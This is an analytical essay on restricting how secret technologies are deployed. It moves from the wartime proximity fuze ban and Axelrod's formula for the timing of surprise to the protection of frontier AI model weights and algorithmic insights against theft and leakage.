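# Limiting where powerful AI is deployed to reduce the risk of theft and leakage

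## What does holding back a secret technology protect?

An operational restriction is a rule that limits who may use a working technology, and where, when or in what form, so that rivals do not obtain it. Armed forces impose such rules on equipment that an enemy might capture, and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a related choice about their models. The owner gives up the benefits of the uses the rule prevents, but if the rule works, rivals go without the technology for longer.

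The Allies faced the problem in the Second World War with the proximity fuze, a miniature radio set inside a shell that detonated it near a target. Gunners first wanted it for use against aircraft, but it could also burst shells just above the ground and send fragments down into soldiers' foxholes. Some shells fail to go off, however, and on land the enemy can collect them. So the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed British and American strategy together, banned the fuze wherever the enemy might recover a dud. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) notes that the ban confined the fuze to fighting at sea and kept warships from using it even to bombard enemy-held coasts. Artillery crews did not fire it at ground troops until the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944, when, by Howeth's account, the results were devastating.

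### What a rival can gain

A dud proximity fuze recovered by the enemy could have hurt the Allies in several ways. Generals in the US Army Air Forces feared that the enemy would use the fuze against Allied planes, according to Kevin Allen in Warfare History Network. *Proximity fuze*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, mentions another fear, that the Germans would find a way to jam the fuze's radio.

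The generals feared that German engineers would copy the fuze. Even with a dud in hand, the engineers would still have had to reverse-engineer it and then manufacture parts that American industry had struggled to make. The fuze's vacuum tubes had to withstand an acceleration 20,000 times that of gravity, and US firms spent the second half of 1941 testing and redesigning them.

A rival may also learn the method without copying the device. Knowing how to make a vacuum tube that survives being fired from a gun would have helped with other fuzes and shells, including some the Allies had not thought of. This loss may take longer to notice than a copy, but it can outlast the original device because the rival can use the knowledge in later designs.

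A countermeasure, meaning a device or tactic that defeats the technology, requires less from a rival than copying the technology does. To jam a radio fuze, an enemy needs to know how its signal behaves but doesn't need a tube factory. A good enough jammer also leaves the original owner without a working fuze, whereas after a successful copy both sides have one.

Not all of these losses depend on capture. A method can leak through a document or an engineer's memory, and an enemy may be able to develop a countermeasure just by watching the technology at work. Pilots who attacked Allied ships could see shells bursting beside them, even though the duds sank. A ban on use near the enemy also does not stop spies. Julius Rosenberg, who worked for a US defence contractor, stole a working proximity fuze and delivered it to Soviet intelligence.

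The US Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive on making weapons hard to take apart and study, lists similar dangers: countermeasures, unintended transfer of technology (a phrase broad enough to cover both copies and methods), and alteration of a system by someone who has reverse-engineered it. Alteration matters much more for an AI model than for a shell, because a person who holds a copy of the model can retrain it until its safeguards are gone.

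This kind of protection lasts only for a time. The department's page *What Is Anti Tamper* claims only that such measures add "longevity" to critical technology, which seems right. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the same property of AI techniques "shelf life". It can run out because the field moves on and the technique becomes obsolete, or because somebody else discovers it independently. Some techniques, they write, give an advantage for only weeks. An owner who holds one of those back for a year limits its use for the whole year but protects an advantage for only a few weeks of it.

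### Restricting by place, user, time and form

The fuze ban restricted where the fuze could be used, based on whether the enemy could recover the shells after they were fired. It could therefore allow the fuze in the middle of a naval battle but forbid it in a quiet sector on land. The nearest equivalent in AI is a rule about which buildings or countries may house the computers that hold a model.

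Restriction by user limits who can use a technology, but not where they use it. A government may equip its own forces with a technology and refuse it to an ally. An AI company may offer a model only to customers it has approved, which is called restricted release. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the early example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that outsiders could use only with approval.

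A restriction by time keeps the technology in reserve until a certain date, or until the need is great enough. The fuze ban also came to work this way, since the Chiefs relaxed it in steps during 1944 as German flying bombs fell on London and then Antwerp. Delay is attractive when the technology will stay secret, but much less so when rivals are close to the same discovery, because the owner may wait and lose the advantage anyway.

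Restriction by form means releasing the technology in a sealed or weakened version. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes two ways to seal a weapon: encrypting its software, and coating its hardware so that anyone who tries to extract a component is likely to damage it. Sealing suits equipment that will eventually leave its owner's control, which GAO notes can happen through export, theft, or loss in combat or on routine missions. It also requires someone to decide which parts are critical, and GAO found that one programme office could classify a technology as critical while another did not. Sealing a component in one weapon gives little protection if the same component is left unsealed in another.

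Releasing a weakened version is also difficult because, according to Shevlane, no amount of disclosure of "how to" information permits only the good uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers thought its output was too often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could either do nothing with it or find substitute code online and have the whole chatbot. The developers were worried about harmful output, not rivals, but a company that published half a secret to keep the other half from competitors could run into the same problem.

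### Weights and algorithmic insights

RAND (2024) defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced AI models at the time of its development. Most are large language models or similar models, which take in text and often images and produce text or computer code. A developer makes one by running a training program on an enormous amount of data. The program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well.

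Almost everything a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations into which the weights fit, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and in 2024 RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

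The comparison with captured equipment is weakest here. A German engineer who found a dud fuze would still have had a lot of work to do before he could make use of it, while a stolen weights file runs as well for the thief as for the owner. The owner also can't recover the file, because the thief can make more copies. RAND counted one certain leak of this kind by 2024, and possibly a second, involving models that were among the best available when they leaked.

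Algorithmic insights correspond to the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as the novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including ways to train a model, to improve it after its main training, and to run it more cheaply. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers use the judgments to train it further. A rival who had stolen that technique before its publication could have made every later model of its own more useful, though the theft would not have given it a model to run.

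From 2012 to 2023, algorithmic improvements like these halved the computing power language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. But a stolen technique is of little use to someone without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, so the same leak can be trivial or serious depending on which rival gets it.

Weights and insights also differ in how they leak. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers. An insight may fit into a few sentences, and it exists in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who use it. Participants in the RAND study's workshop thought that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call. Access to weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them. A rule about where a model may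 run could therefore do a lot to protect the weights but very little to protect an idea that researchers discuss in conversation.

AI has a rough equivalent of countermeasures. If a bank uses a model to screen payments, a fraudster who can test the model freely may find transactions that get past it, even without its weights or training methods. It is harder to say what it would mean to defeat a general-purpose model sold as an assistant, and for such a model the theft of weights and leakage of insights are larger concerns.

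### Remote access and internal deployment

A company can let people use a model without giving them the weights by keeping the model on servers it controls and offering remote access. Users reach the model through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Shevlane describes this as the difference between software as information and software as a tool, and compares remote access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The company can cancel a user's remote access, but it cannot take back a file that the user has downloaded, and the user can pass that file on.

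Using the fuze against an enemy meant sending the enemy the fuze itself, whereas a language model can serve millions of people remotely without giving them its weights. Remote access therefore removes much of the conflict between use and secrecy, but not all of it. A rival can collect the model's answers and use them to train its own model (distillation), and the company still has to defend its servers wherever it puts them.

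Internal deployment is the most restrictive way to use a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Staff might use the model to write software or speed up research on its successor. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more of their best systems internal for competitive reasons, since a company with a lead in automated research could use it to extend that lead.

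Keeping a model internal may hinder a rival's engineers, but it also leaves regulators and the public with less information about the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that external deployment generates signals outsiders can observe, while internal deployment does not. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it remains an open question whether the European Union's main AI law covers internal deployment at all.

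### Theft and misuse

Public debate about limiting access to AI often treats two aims as one. One aim is to stop a rival from obtaining the weights or the methods. The other is to stop people from doing harm with the model, for instance by getting its help with a cyberattack, which a customer can do through an ordinary account without stealing anything. The two are easy to confuse because a single arrangement can serve both. By Shevlane's account, OpenAI had commercial motives for keeping GPT-3 behind an interface and was also worried about mass-produced disinformation.

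Preventing misuse and preventing theft mostly require different tools. In October 2024, Anthropic published separate plans for each under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Against misuse, it planned filters that check requests and answers as they pass, monitoring afterward, and quick repairs when users find a way around the safeguards. A filter on answers doesn't stop someone who has broken into the server. The plans against theft included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, dividing sensitive information among staff, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Approval rules for staff, in turn, don't address harmful requests from customers.

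If a company takes a model off its public interface, outsiders can no longer misuse it that way. But the company still stores the weights, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay from a group that evaluates AI systems, argues that possessing them remains a risk unless security is strong. Withholding a model therefore protects better against misuse by customers than against theft by spies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is consistent with this reasoning. For a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, but its requirement for adequate security on the weights also covers internal use and further development.

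The aims do overlap in one way, because whoever steals the weights can remove the safeguards and then misuse the model without any filter catching it. But the models that are most dangerous in the wrong hands do not always need the most protection from expert thieves. Google uses RAND's five-level security scale. For models that would help groups with low to medium resources build chemical or biological weapons, it recommends a level slightly above two, because the groups who would gain most are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. It recommends level four for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, because a well-equipped thief could use such a model to build much more powerful ones. Google adds that these recommendations will do little good unless the whole field follows them, since securing one model protects nobody if a similar one is easy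 to get elsewhere.

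## When is a secret worth using if use may reveal it?

A government that uses a secret resource to surprise an opponent usually risks exposing it, so it has to decide whether the present occasion is important enough or whether to hold the resource back in the hope of a more valuable use later. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) offers a mathematical model for making this decision. The model is meant to cover anything that lets one government surprise another, including spies, cracked codes and new weapons.

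One of his examples is the double agent, a spy whom one side trusts but who works for the other. Britain ran such agents against Germany in the Second World War. A double agent keeps the enemy's trust by sending reports that are mostly true. The agent's controllers can then slip in a large lie, such as where an invasion will land, but once the troops come ashore somewhere else, the enemy may never believe the agent again. Using the agent for a minor deception would therefore be a waste, but if the controllers wait too long, the enemy may unmask the agent first.

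Axelrod illustrated the problem with a dice game in which the player decides in advance how high a roll to wait for. His figures fit a game where each roll costs $3.50 and the player can collect only once, at $3 per spot. A player who accepts any roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, the highest possible. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays for too many rolls.

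The calculation assumes that the player cares only about average winnings and never runs out of money while waiting. A country that is losing a war may not be able to wait.

### The formula

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to methods of breaking into a rival's computers. Many of these methods depend on a zero-day exploit, which uses a previously unknown software flaw. Using the exploit may alert the target, who then repairs the flaw. But if the attacker waits, someone may find and repair it anyway.

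The model has six quantities:

- The stakes, s, are what a use would be worth in the current period. The owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones, and cannot influence them.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the secret stays usable for another period if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it stays usable for another period if the owner does not use it now.
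- The discount factor, w, converts next period's gains into today's terms. If w is 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest stakes at which the owner chooses to use the secret.
- G(T) is the average gain when the owner does use it. If the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6 and the threshold is 5, the owner acts only on a 5 or a 6, so G(T) is 5.5.

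The stakes depend on both the secret and the occasion. A secret about tanks, to use Axelrod's example, is worth little in a battle fought mainly in the air. A secret can have high stealth even if the enemy notices its use. The proximity fuze had high stealth at sea because the duds sank and the enemy could not recover them. Persistence is close to what the RAND study of AI techniques calls shelf life.

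Let V be the value of the secret to its owner. In a period when the stakes reach the threshold, the owner collects G(T) on average and keeps the secret with probability S, which is worth wSV. In any other period the owner collects nothing and keeps the secret with probability P, which is worth wPV. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

V = Pr(s≥T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s≥T)] × wPV

V appears on both sides because an owner who still has the secret next period faces the same decision again. Moving every term with V to the left gives

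V × [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T) × w(P − S)] = Pr(s≥T) × G(T)

and dividing by the bracket gives the formula:

V = Pr(s≥T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T)w(P − S)]

The best threshold maximizes V. For a single decision, using the secret brings s now plus wSV later, while waiting brings wPV, so the owner should use it whenever s is at least w(P − S)V. That amount is the extra risk of losing the secret through use, multiplied by what the secret would be worth next period.

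### A secret that lasts and a secret that expires

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the secret almost always reveals it (S = 0.1). The table compares a secret that would probably last the year if unused (P = 0.95) with one that would probably expire (P = 0.3).

| Threshold T | Chance of use each year | G(T) | V if P = 0.95 | V if P = 0.3 |
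|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.85 | **3.85** |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 4.26 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5.0 | **4.74** | 3.05 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 3.67 | 1.32 |

For a threshold of 4 and P = 0.95, the numerator is the chance of use times the average gain, or 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The denominator is the sum of 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145 and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.3825, which is 0.5275. Dividing 2.5 by 0.5275 gives 4.74.

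The owner of the lasting secret should wait for stakes of at least 4, which yields about 23 per cent more value than using it at the first chance. The owner of an advantage that will soon expire anyway should use it at once, even at stakes of 1, and would lose about a fifth of its value by waiting for stakes of 4. An AI technique that rivals will discover within months belongs in the right-hand column, even if it is clever.

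The first row is the same for both secrets because persistence makes no difference to an owner who never waits.

### When waiting pays

Axelrod and Iliev name three conditions that favour patience: low stealth, high persistence, and large stakes in rare events.

Stealth and persistence both make a secret more valuable, but greater stealth lowers the best threshold for using it, while greater persistence raises it. In one of the paper's tables, persistence stays at 0.8 while stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The best threshold falls from 3 to 1, since an owner who can expect to use the secret again has little reason to save it. In another table, stealth is always half of persistence, and the best threshold rises from 1 to 4 as persistence rises from 0.1 to 1.

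Persistence also depends on how often opportunities come. A secret with a 95 per cent chance of lasting through any one year has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten. Axelrod noted that this can give governments a reason to use a secret in peacetime, when important events are far apart, perhaps to influence what weapons an opponent buys. When more people look for software flaws, somebody is more likely to find a given flaw and sell it to the target, so an attacker who already holds it should be less willing to wait.

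The third condition is how much the stakes vary. A criminal who steals credit card numbers earns about the same from them in any month, so he gains nothing by waiting. But in international affairs, the most important events matter far more than typical ones. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the payoffs on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With those payoffs and the other numbers from the example above, the owner of the lasting secret should wait for one of the top two faces instead of the top three. Even the secret with P = 0.3 is worth saving when the payoff is only 1 or 2. The owner of a short-lived secret should therefore use it at once only if no future occasion is likely to be much more important than the present one.

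Someone who sees no attacks while little is at stake should not conclude that a rival cannot attack, because the rival may be saving its means of attack for when the stakes are higher.

So far, the owner can choose only when to use the secret, and its stealth is fixed. But restricting where or in what form the secret is used can change its stealth. If the lasting secret has a stealth of 0.9 in some setting, its best threshold there is 1 and its value is about 18.4, almost four times as much as before. Allowing the proximity fuze at sea while banning it on land follows this logic, and offering an AI model by remote access follows similar reasoning.

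### Stuxnet

Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm sped up some of the centrifuges in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them, and kept the control panel from showing the change. It temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and escaped detection for 17 months.

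Axelrod and Iliev judged that Stuxnet had fairly good stealth, given those 17 months, and probably low persistence, because it relied on four zero-day exploits. They also thought the attackers saw the stakes as very high, since delaying Iran's nuclear programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a weapon. All three judgments favour immediate use, which is apparently what happened. They estimated that the attack delayed Iran by about six months.

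The estimate of persistence is open to doubt. As a benchmark, Axelrod and Iliev cite research on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, in which other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of known vulnerabilities over three years. If Stuxnet's four flaws were like those, there was a more than 90 per cent chance that none would be rediscovered within a year. A routine software update or a change at the plant could also have made the worm useless. But if the stakes were as high as the attackers seem to have thought, immediate use was the best choice under the model at almost any level of persistence. The case is therefore consistent with the model, but it is weak evidence about whether persistence influenced the decision.

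Axelrod and Iliev also discuss a resource that they think was used too soon. In September 2010, China halted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. In Axelrod and Iliev's view, China's control of exports had high persistence and very low stealth, so China should have saved it for something more important than the captain's release. They may have underestimated its stealth, however, because China restricted rare earth exports again in 2025 and again disrupted foreign manufacturers.

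Axelrod and Iliev took the model to explain a government's timing when the two matched, but concluded that China had made a mistake when its timing did not fit. This is reasonable for a model of what an owner ought to do, but it means the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

### The cost of giving a rival the secret

The formula counts only the owner's lost chance to use the secret again, and leaves out what a rival might do with it. But the generals who worried about the proximity fuze feared that Germany would copy it and use the copies against Allied aircraft, which would have done harm beyond the loss of the advantage.

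Stuxnet raised a version of this problem when its code escaped from Natanz. Axelrod and Iliev write that the attackers should have included the consequences of an escape in G(T). They cite the damage from breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer, and the benefit of alerting people in charge of infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere to the danger.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that including losses within G(T) is not enough. They also find the stakes too vague to measure, since every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political setting. Their own model replaces the stakes with gains that change over time and adds a separate loss that begins once the target discovers the weapon. If the gains and losses stay constant, the attacker should deploy the weapon immediately or never, because waiting brings no better opportunity.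 If the gains fluctuate unpredictably, waiting can be better. In their simulations of Stuxnet, which assumed low persistence, high stealth and a significant loss, immediate use was always best when gains changed little from one period to the next, but in only about 35 per cent of runs when they changed a lot.

The losses that Paulson and Griffin discuss are mainly diplomatic, such as the damage to relations after Germany learned of the alleged American tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. A small change to Axelrod and Iliev's formula, which neither pair of researchers makes, can show the effect of copying. Let L be the expected copying loss from each use, meaning the probability that the use gives the secret to a rival multiplied by the harm the rival would then do. A one-in-five chance of a harm of 10, for instance, makes L equal to 2. Subtracting L from the average gain gives

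V = Pr(s≥T)[G(T) − L] / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T)w(P − S)]

With P = 0.3 and L = 2, the values for thresholds from 1 to 6 are 1.65, 1.89, 1.96, 1.83, 1.48 and 0.88. The best threshold is 3, up from 1 without the copying loss. When the stakes are 1 or 2, the owner should therefore hold back even a secret that will probably expire within the year. For the lasting secret, with P = 0.95, the best threshold rises from 4 to 5.

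A much smaller loss would also change the decision. In the P = 0.3 case, the owner should pass up stakes of 1 if L is above about 0.38. If L is greater than 6, the highest stakes available, the owner should never use the secret.

L should include only the harm that use adds. If a secret has low persistence because a rival is about to discover it independently, use only brings the harm forward, so L is small. But L can be large for a short-lived secret if the owner's advantage and the rival's would end for different reasons. For example, a target may be about to repair the flaw that an attacker relies on, while the attacker's own computers still have it. The formula also counts the loss at every use, although a rival needs to copy a secret only once. This matters little when S is 0.1 and a second use is unlikely, but it would overstate the harm from using something daily.

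For AI, the copying loss L may be the most important part of the calculation. A company whose model weights are stolen can still run the model, so the original formula would count the theft as almost no loss. Nearly all of the harm comes from what the thief does with the copy, including competing with the company, and only L covers that harm.

### Opponents who grow suspicious

Treating the value of stealth as constant also implies that the tenth use of a secret is no riskier than the first. That may be true of shells fired at sea, but an opponent who keeps losing in unlikely ways will start to suspect a secret, which makes later uses riskier.

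*Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models this growing suspicion, motivated by wartime codebreaking. In each period, a player with secret information about an opponent's next move can use it to score a point, or deliberately miss and score nothing. The opponent thinks the player is guessing and keeps a running estimate of how often the guesses succeed. If the estimate rises above a limit, she ends the game.

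Suppose she begins as if she had seen one success in six tries, and her limit is one in three. After one success, her estimate is two in seven, still below the limit. A second success would raise it to three in eight, above the limit, and end the game with the player on two points. If the player instead misses once after the first success, her estimate drops to two in eight. The next success brings it exactly to the limit, and one more ends the game with the player on three points. The player could keep the game going forever by missing twice for every further success.

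The best plan depends on the discount factor. In this example, an impatient player, with a discount factor below about 0.62, should take two points immediately. A player with a factor between 0.62 and 0.75 should miss once and then take the last two points. A more patient player should never let the game end. At 0.9, the value in the earlier examples, the player would eventually ignore the secret two times out of three.

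Holding back is more useful in Wang's model than in Axelrod and Iliev's, where not using a secret only avoids a risk. In Wang's model, each miss also lowers the opponent's suspicion and makes a later success safer. But every success is worth the same, so the player has no reason to save the secret for an important occasion. Wang points out that if rewards varied, it would sometimes be best to miss even when a success would be safe. The model also suits secrets that an opponent infers from a pattern better than equipment an enemy can pick up, since one dud fuze might have been enough to reveal the secret.

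The model's main limitation, as Wang acknowledges, is that the opponent is "mechanical". The opponent updates her estimate and compares it with the limit, but does not consider that the player might be missing on purpose. A real opponent would probably notice a repeated pattern of several failures followed by a success.

*Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models a target who considers whether it is being spied on. In each period the target acts on private information, and a spy may or may not be able to observe its actions. The target can act misleadingly to throw off a possible spy, but doing so leaves the target worse off in other ways. A spy who cannot observe anything has no reason to make a bold move, so a bold move reveals that the spy has been observing the target.

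No predictable schedule works for the spy in this game. If the target knew that the spy would stay quiet in a given period, the target would act openly, and the spy would then do better by striking. So the spy strikes at random until the target's suspicion is low. Once it is low enough, the target stops trying to mislead, and a spy who is listening always strikes. Axelrod assumed that the stakes do not depend on whether the owner uses the secret, but here each quiet period makes the target less suspicious and more open, which makes a later strike more valuable.

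## What did keeping the proximity fuze out of land battles gain and cost?

Allied commanders had to decide when to risk the secret of the proximity fuze, which is the choice that Axelrod's threshold rule describes, though they had no formula for making it. They used the fuze at sea from January 1943 and kept it out of land battles in Europe until December 1944. The ban probably made sense in 1943. By the autumn of 1944 it protected much less, and soldiers may have died because of it, though nobody has measured how many.

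### Why an unexploded shell mattered

A shell with a contact fuze has to hit an aircraft to explode. A time fuze goes off after a set interval, and an error of a fraction of a second can put the burst too far away to do damage. The proximity fuze avoided both problems with a radio that transmitted as the shell flew. When the shell came near an aircraft or the ground, some of the signal bounced back.

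The echo returned at a slightly different frequency from the outgoing signal because the shell and the target were moving relative to each other (the Doppler effect). Inside the fuze, the two signals combined into a low-frequency beat. Its frequency was twice the closing speed divided by the radio wavelength, so a shell closing at 300 metres per second, with a wavelength of 1.5 metres, would produce 400 beats per second. The beat grew stronger as the shell neared the target. According to the wartime reports in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, an electronic switch set off the detonator once the beat reached a chosen strength. Engineers could therefore control the burst distance by adjusting the amplifier.

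The same principle worked over land. According to NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, a shell that bursts in the air can reach men in foxholes and covers more ground than one that bursts on the surface, where much of the energy goes into digging a crater. Army testers exploded shells above boards laid on the ground to find the best height, which Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy* gives as about 30 feet for a 75 mm shell and 72 feet for a 240 mm one. Gunners could already get air bursts from time fuzes, but they usually needed an observer to correct the timing, which was hard at night or in fog.

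Even after years of improvement, new fuzes worked only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, according to the wartime reports. Some failed by bursting too early, which destroyed the fuze, but others were duds that came down whole. Defense Media Network's *The Creation of the Proximity Fuze* quotes an estimate that perhaps 30 per cent were duds. Duds fired from a ship would have sunk to the seabed, but at that rate an artillery battalion that fired 1,000 rounds would have left about 300 of them in enemy territory.

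The fuze's developers knew how much someone could learn from a recovered shell, because they had fired test shells straight up over a farm, collected them and taken them apart to see what had broken.

### How the Allies relaxed the ban

Some people opposed the fuze before it had a working design. General Henry Arnold, the chief of the US Army Air Forces, was among those who advised against developing it, Invention & Technology reports. But the Navy wanted it urgently. According to Allen, a senior officer on the project compared each month's delay to the loss of a cruiser. Restricting the fuze to use at sea let the Navy have it and largely met the generals' objection. It also matched the order of development, since engineers worked first for the US Navy, then for the British Navy, and then for the two armies.

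The Combined Chiefs of Staff chose the South Pacific for the fuze's first use because Japanese aircraft were causing heavy losses there. On 5 January 1943, the cruiser *Helena* shot down a dive-bomber near Guadalcanal with its second salvo of the new shells. British cruisers in the Mediterranean had the fuze by September. Allen writes that when a dud shell from a ship landed on Sicily that year, headquarters sent a special patrol to get it back.

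Commanders may have applied the ban less strictly against Japan. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes two destroyers firing proximity-fuzed shells at Japanese troops on the atoll of Tarawa in November 1943. The ban, as Howeth describes it, would have forbidden this. Citizendium adds that land-based artillery in the South Pacific used the fuze in 1944. The Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, a copy of the US Army's official history, contradicts both accounts, dating the first ground use to the Ardennes in December 1944. But a looser rule in the Pacific would have been reasonable, since a garrison cut off on an island had little chance of sending a dud home for study.

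In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London, each carrying about a ton of explosive. The Royal Air Force could not stop them all, and the Combined Chiefs reluctantly let antiaircraft crews in Britain use the fuze. The Chiefs accepted a greater risk of leakage because the threat had grown, but they limited that risk by having large numbers of guns moved to the Channel coast, where the crews could fire over water.

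Allied armies depended on the port of Antwerp for supplies, and the crews defending it had to fire over land. The Combined Chiefs approved this use of the fuze too, on 25 October 1944 according to Allen, but the artillery still had to wait to use it.

Sources disagree about what ended the restrictions. Howeth credits the defence of Antwerp with removing every remaining ban. Allen describes a separate release: General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander in Europe, asked for it on 19 December, three days into the German offensive in the Ardennes (the Battle of the Bulge), and the last restrictions ended two days later. First United States Army's *Report of Operations* says that its own artillery first used the fuze on 18 December, a week earlier than expected. The army had already begun demonstrating the fuze to its commanders. If that report is right, the offensive brought the release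 forward by only about a week. Citizendium's version, in which Eisenhower protested and the Pentagon gave way, leaves out this planned release.

At least one officer apparently fired the secret shells without permission. Early on 16 December, Allen writes, German troops attacked a lightly armed American cavalry squadron near Monschau. The squadron called on the 406th Artillery Group, whose commander, Colonel Axelson, had just received the shells but had no authority to fire them. He decided that the emergency outweighed the rule and used them anyway. Within minutes shells were bursting over the attackers' heads, and the attack collapsed.

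First Army's date of 18 December conflicts with this story. The official history also found no sign that two battalions of VIII Corps, which had some of the ammunition, fired it on the first day. But Monschau was in another corps's sector, and an officer who had broken the rule may not have reported it. If Axelson did fire the shells, it is easy to see why. He knew the cavalrymen needed help at once, while the rule protected bomber crews from a danger that might never arise.

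### Results against aircraft

In 1943 US ships fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed and 27,200 time-fuzed five-inch shells at aircraft, according to Howeth. The Navy credited the proximity-fuzed shells with 51 per cent of the hits, though they made up only a quarter of those fired. That makes each one about 3.1 times as effective as a time-fuzed shell. Other estimates range from three to six times.

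| Source | Time-fuzed rounds per aircraft | Gain per round from the proximity fuze |
|---|---|---|
| Howeth, for 1943 | not given | about 3 times, from the figures above |
| Naval Historical Center, from action reports | not given | about 3 times |
| Allen, citing a Navy study | 1,000 | about 4 times |
| Invention & Technology | 2,400 | 3 times in 1943, 6 times by the end of the war |

One of the two figures for time-fuzed shells is more than twice the other, perhaps because they cover different guns or periods. Howeth's comparison partly avoids this problem because it covers both kinds of shell fired from the same type of gun in the same year. It could still be misleading if crews saved the proximity-fuzed shells for particular targets.

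The V-1 figures are harder to interpret. Howeth reports that the defenders destroyed 24 per cent of the bombs they engaged in the first week and 79 per cent in the last month of an 80-day campaign. Allen gives nearly the same rise but says it took about a month. On the last day of large-scale attacks, only four of 104 bombs reached their target.

The fuze was only part of the reason for this. Fighters and barrage balloons brought down some of the bombs. The gunners had also moved to the coast, and they had new radar and computers to aim the guns. Howeth writes that success rose in proportion to the use of proximity-fuzed shells, but other improvements made at the same time could account for part of the gain. Allen credits the antiaircraft guns around Antwerp with shooting down more than 2,000 V-1s by the end of the war.

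### Results against troops

Accounts of the Ardennes differ much more. Baxter (1968) writes in *Scientists Against Time* that the fuze decimated German divisions while aircraft could not fly. In a letter quoted by NavWeaps, General George Patton wrote that his gunners had caught a German battalion trying to cross the Sauer River and killed 702 men "by actual count". Allen mentions estimates from as early as 23 December that proximity-fuzed shells had killed as many as 2,000 German soldiers.

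The official history calls postwar claims that the fuze halted the German advance "grossly exaggerated". It relies on a 1950 study by Royce Thompson, which it describes as rigorous. The Allies had prepared the fuze for about 210,000 rounds on the Continent in December, but most of this was antiaircraft ammunition. The artillery used the fuze only a few times before the Allied counterattack in early January, usually at night or in poor weather, when gunners could not see well enough to correct time-fuzed fire.

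First Army's report is much more favourable. It describes the fuze as "of inestimable aid" in throwing back the offensive and says that many German attacks never reached American lines. Gunners also largely closed the main roads within 23,000 yards of the front, day and night. But the report also says that early results were disappointing, because many units were overly cautious and still experimenting.

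Part of the disagreement may be about dates. First Army's report covers the fighting up to 22 February 1945, while the official history's criticism concerns the German advance in December. The fuze may have done little to stop that advance but a good deal of damage to the Germans as they withdrew. For December, the official history is more convincing because it draws on a study of how often gunners used the fuze, while First Army's artillery staff were assessing their own work. Patton's count may be accurate, but a battalion caught at a river crossing was an unusually good target.

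### What Germany could have done with a fuze

The official accounts say little about what the Combined Chiefs feared. Howeth mentions the need to keep the fuze's details from the enemy, and the wartime Navy reports refer to "security considerations". The claim that the Chiefs feared copying and jamming comes from later accounts such as Allen's and Invention & Technology's.

Of the two, copying would have done more harm. Allen notes that German bombers had almost disappeared by the time the US Army had a proximity-fuzed rocket to fire at them, whereas the Allies kept sending bombers over Germany. If German gunners had gained as much from the fuze as American ships did, each shell they fired at those bombers would have been three to six times as effective. The fuze could therefore have been worth more to Germany's air defences than it was to Allied ones in Europe.

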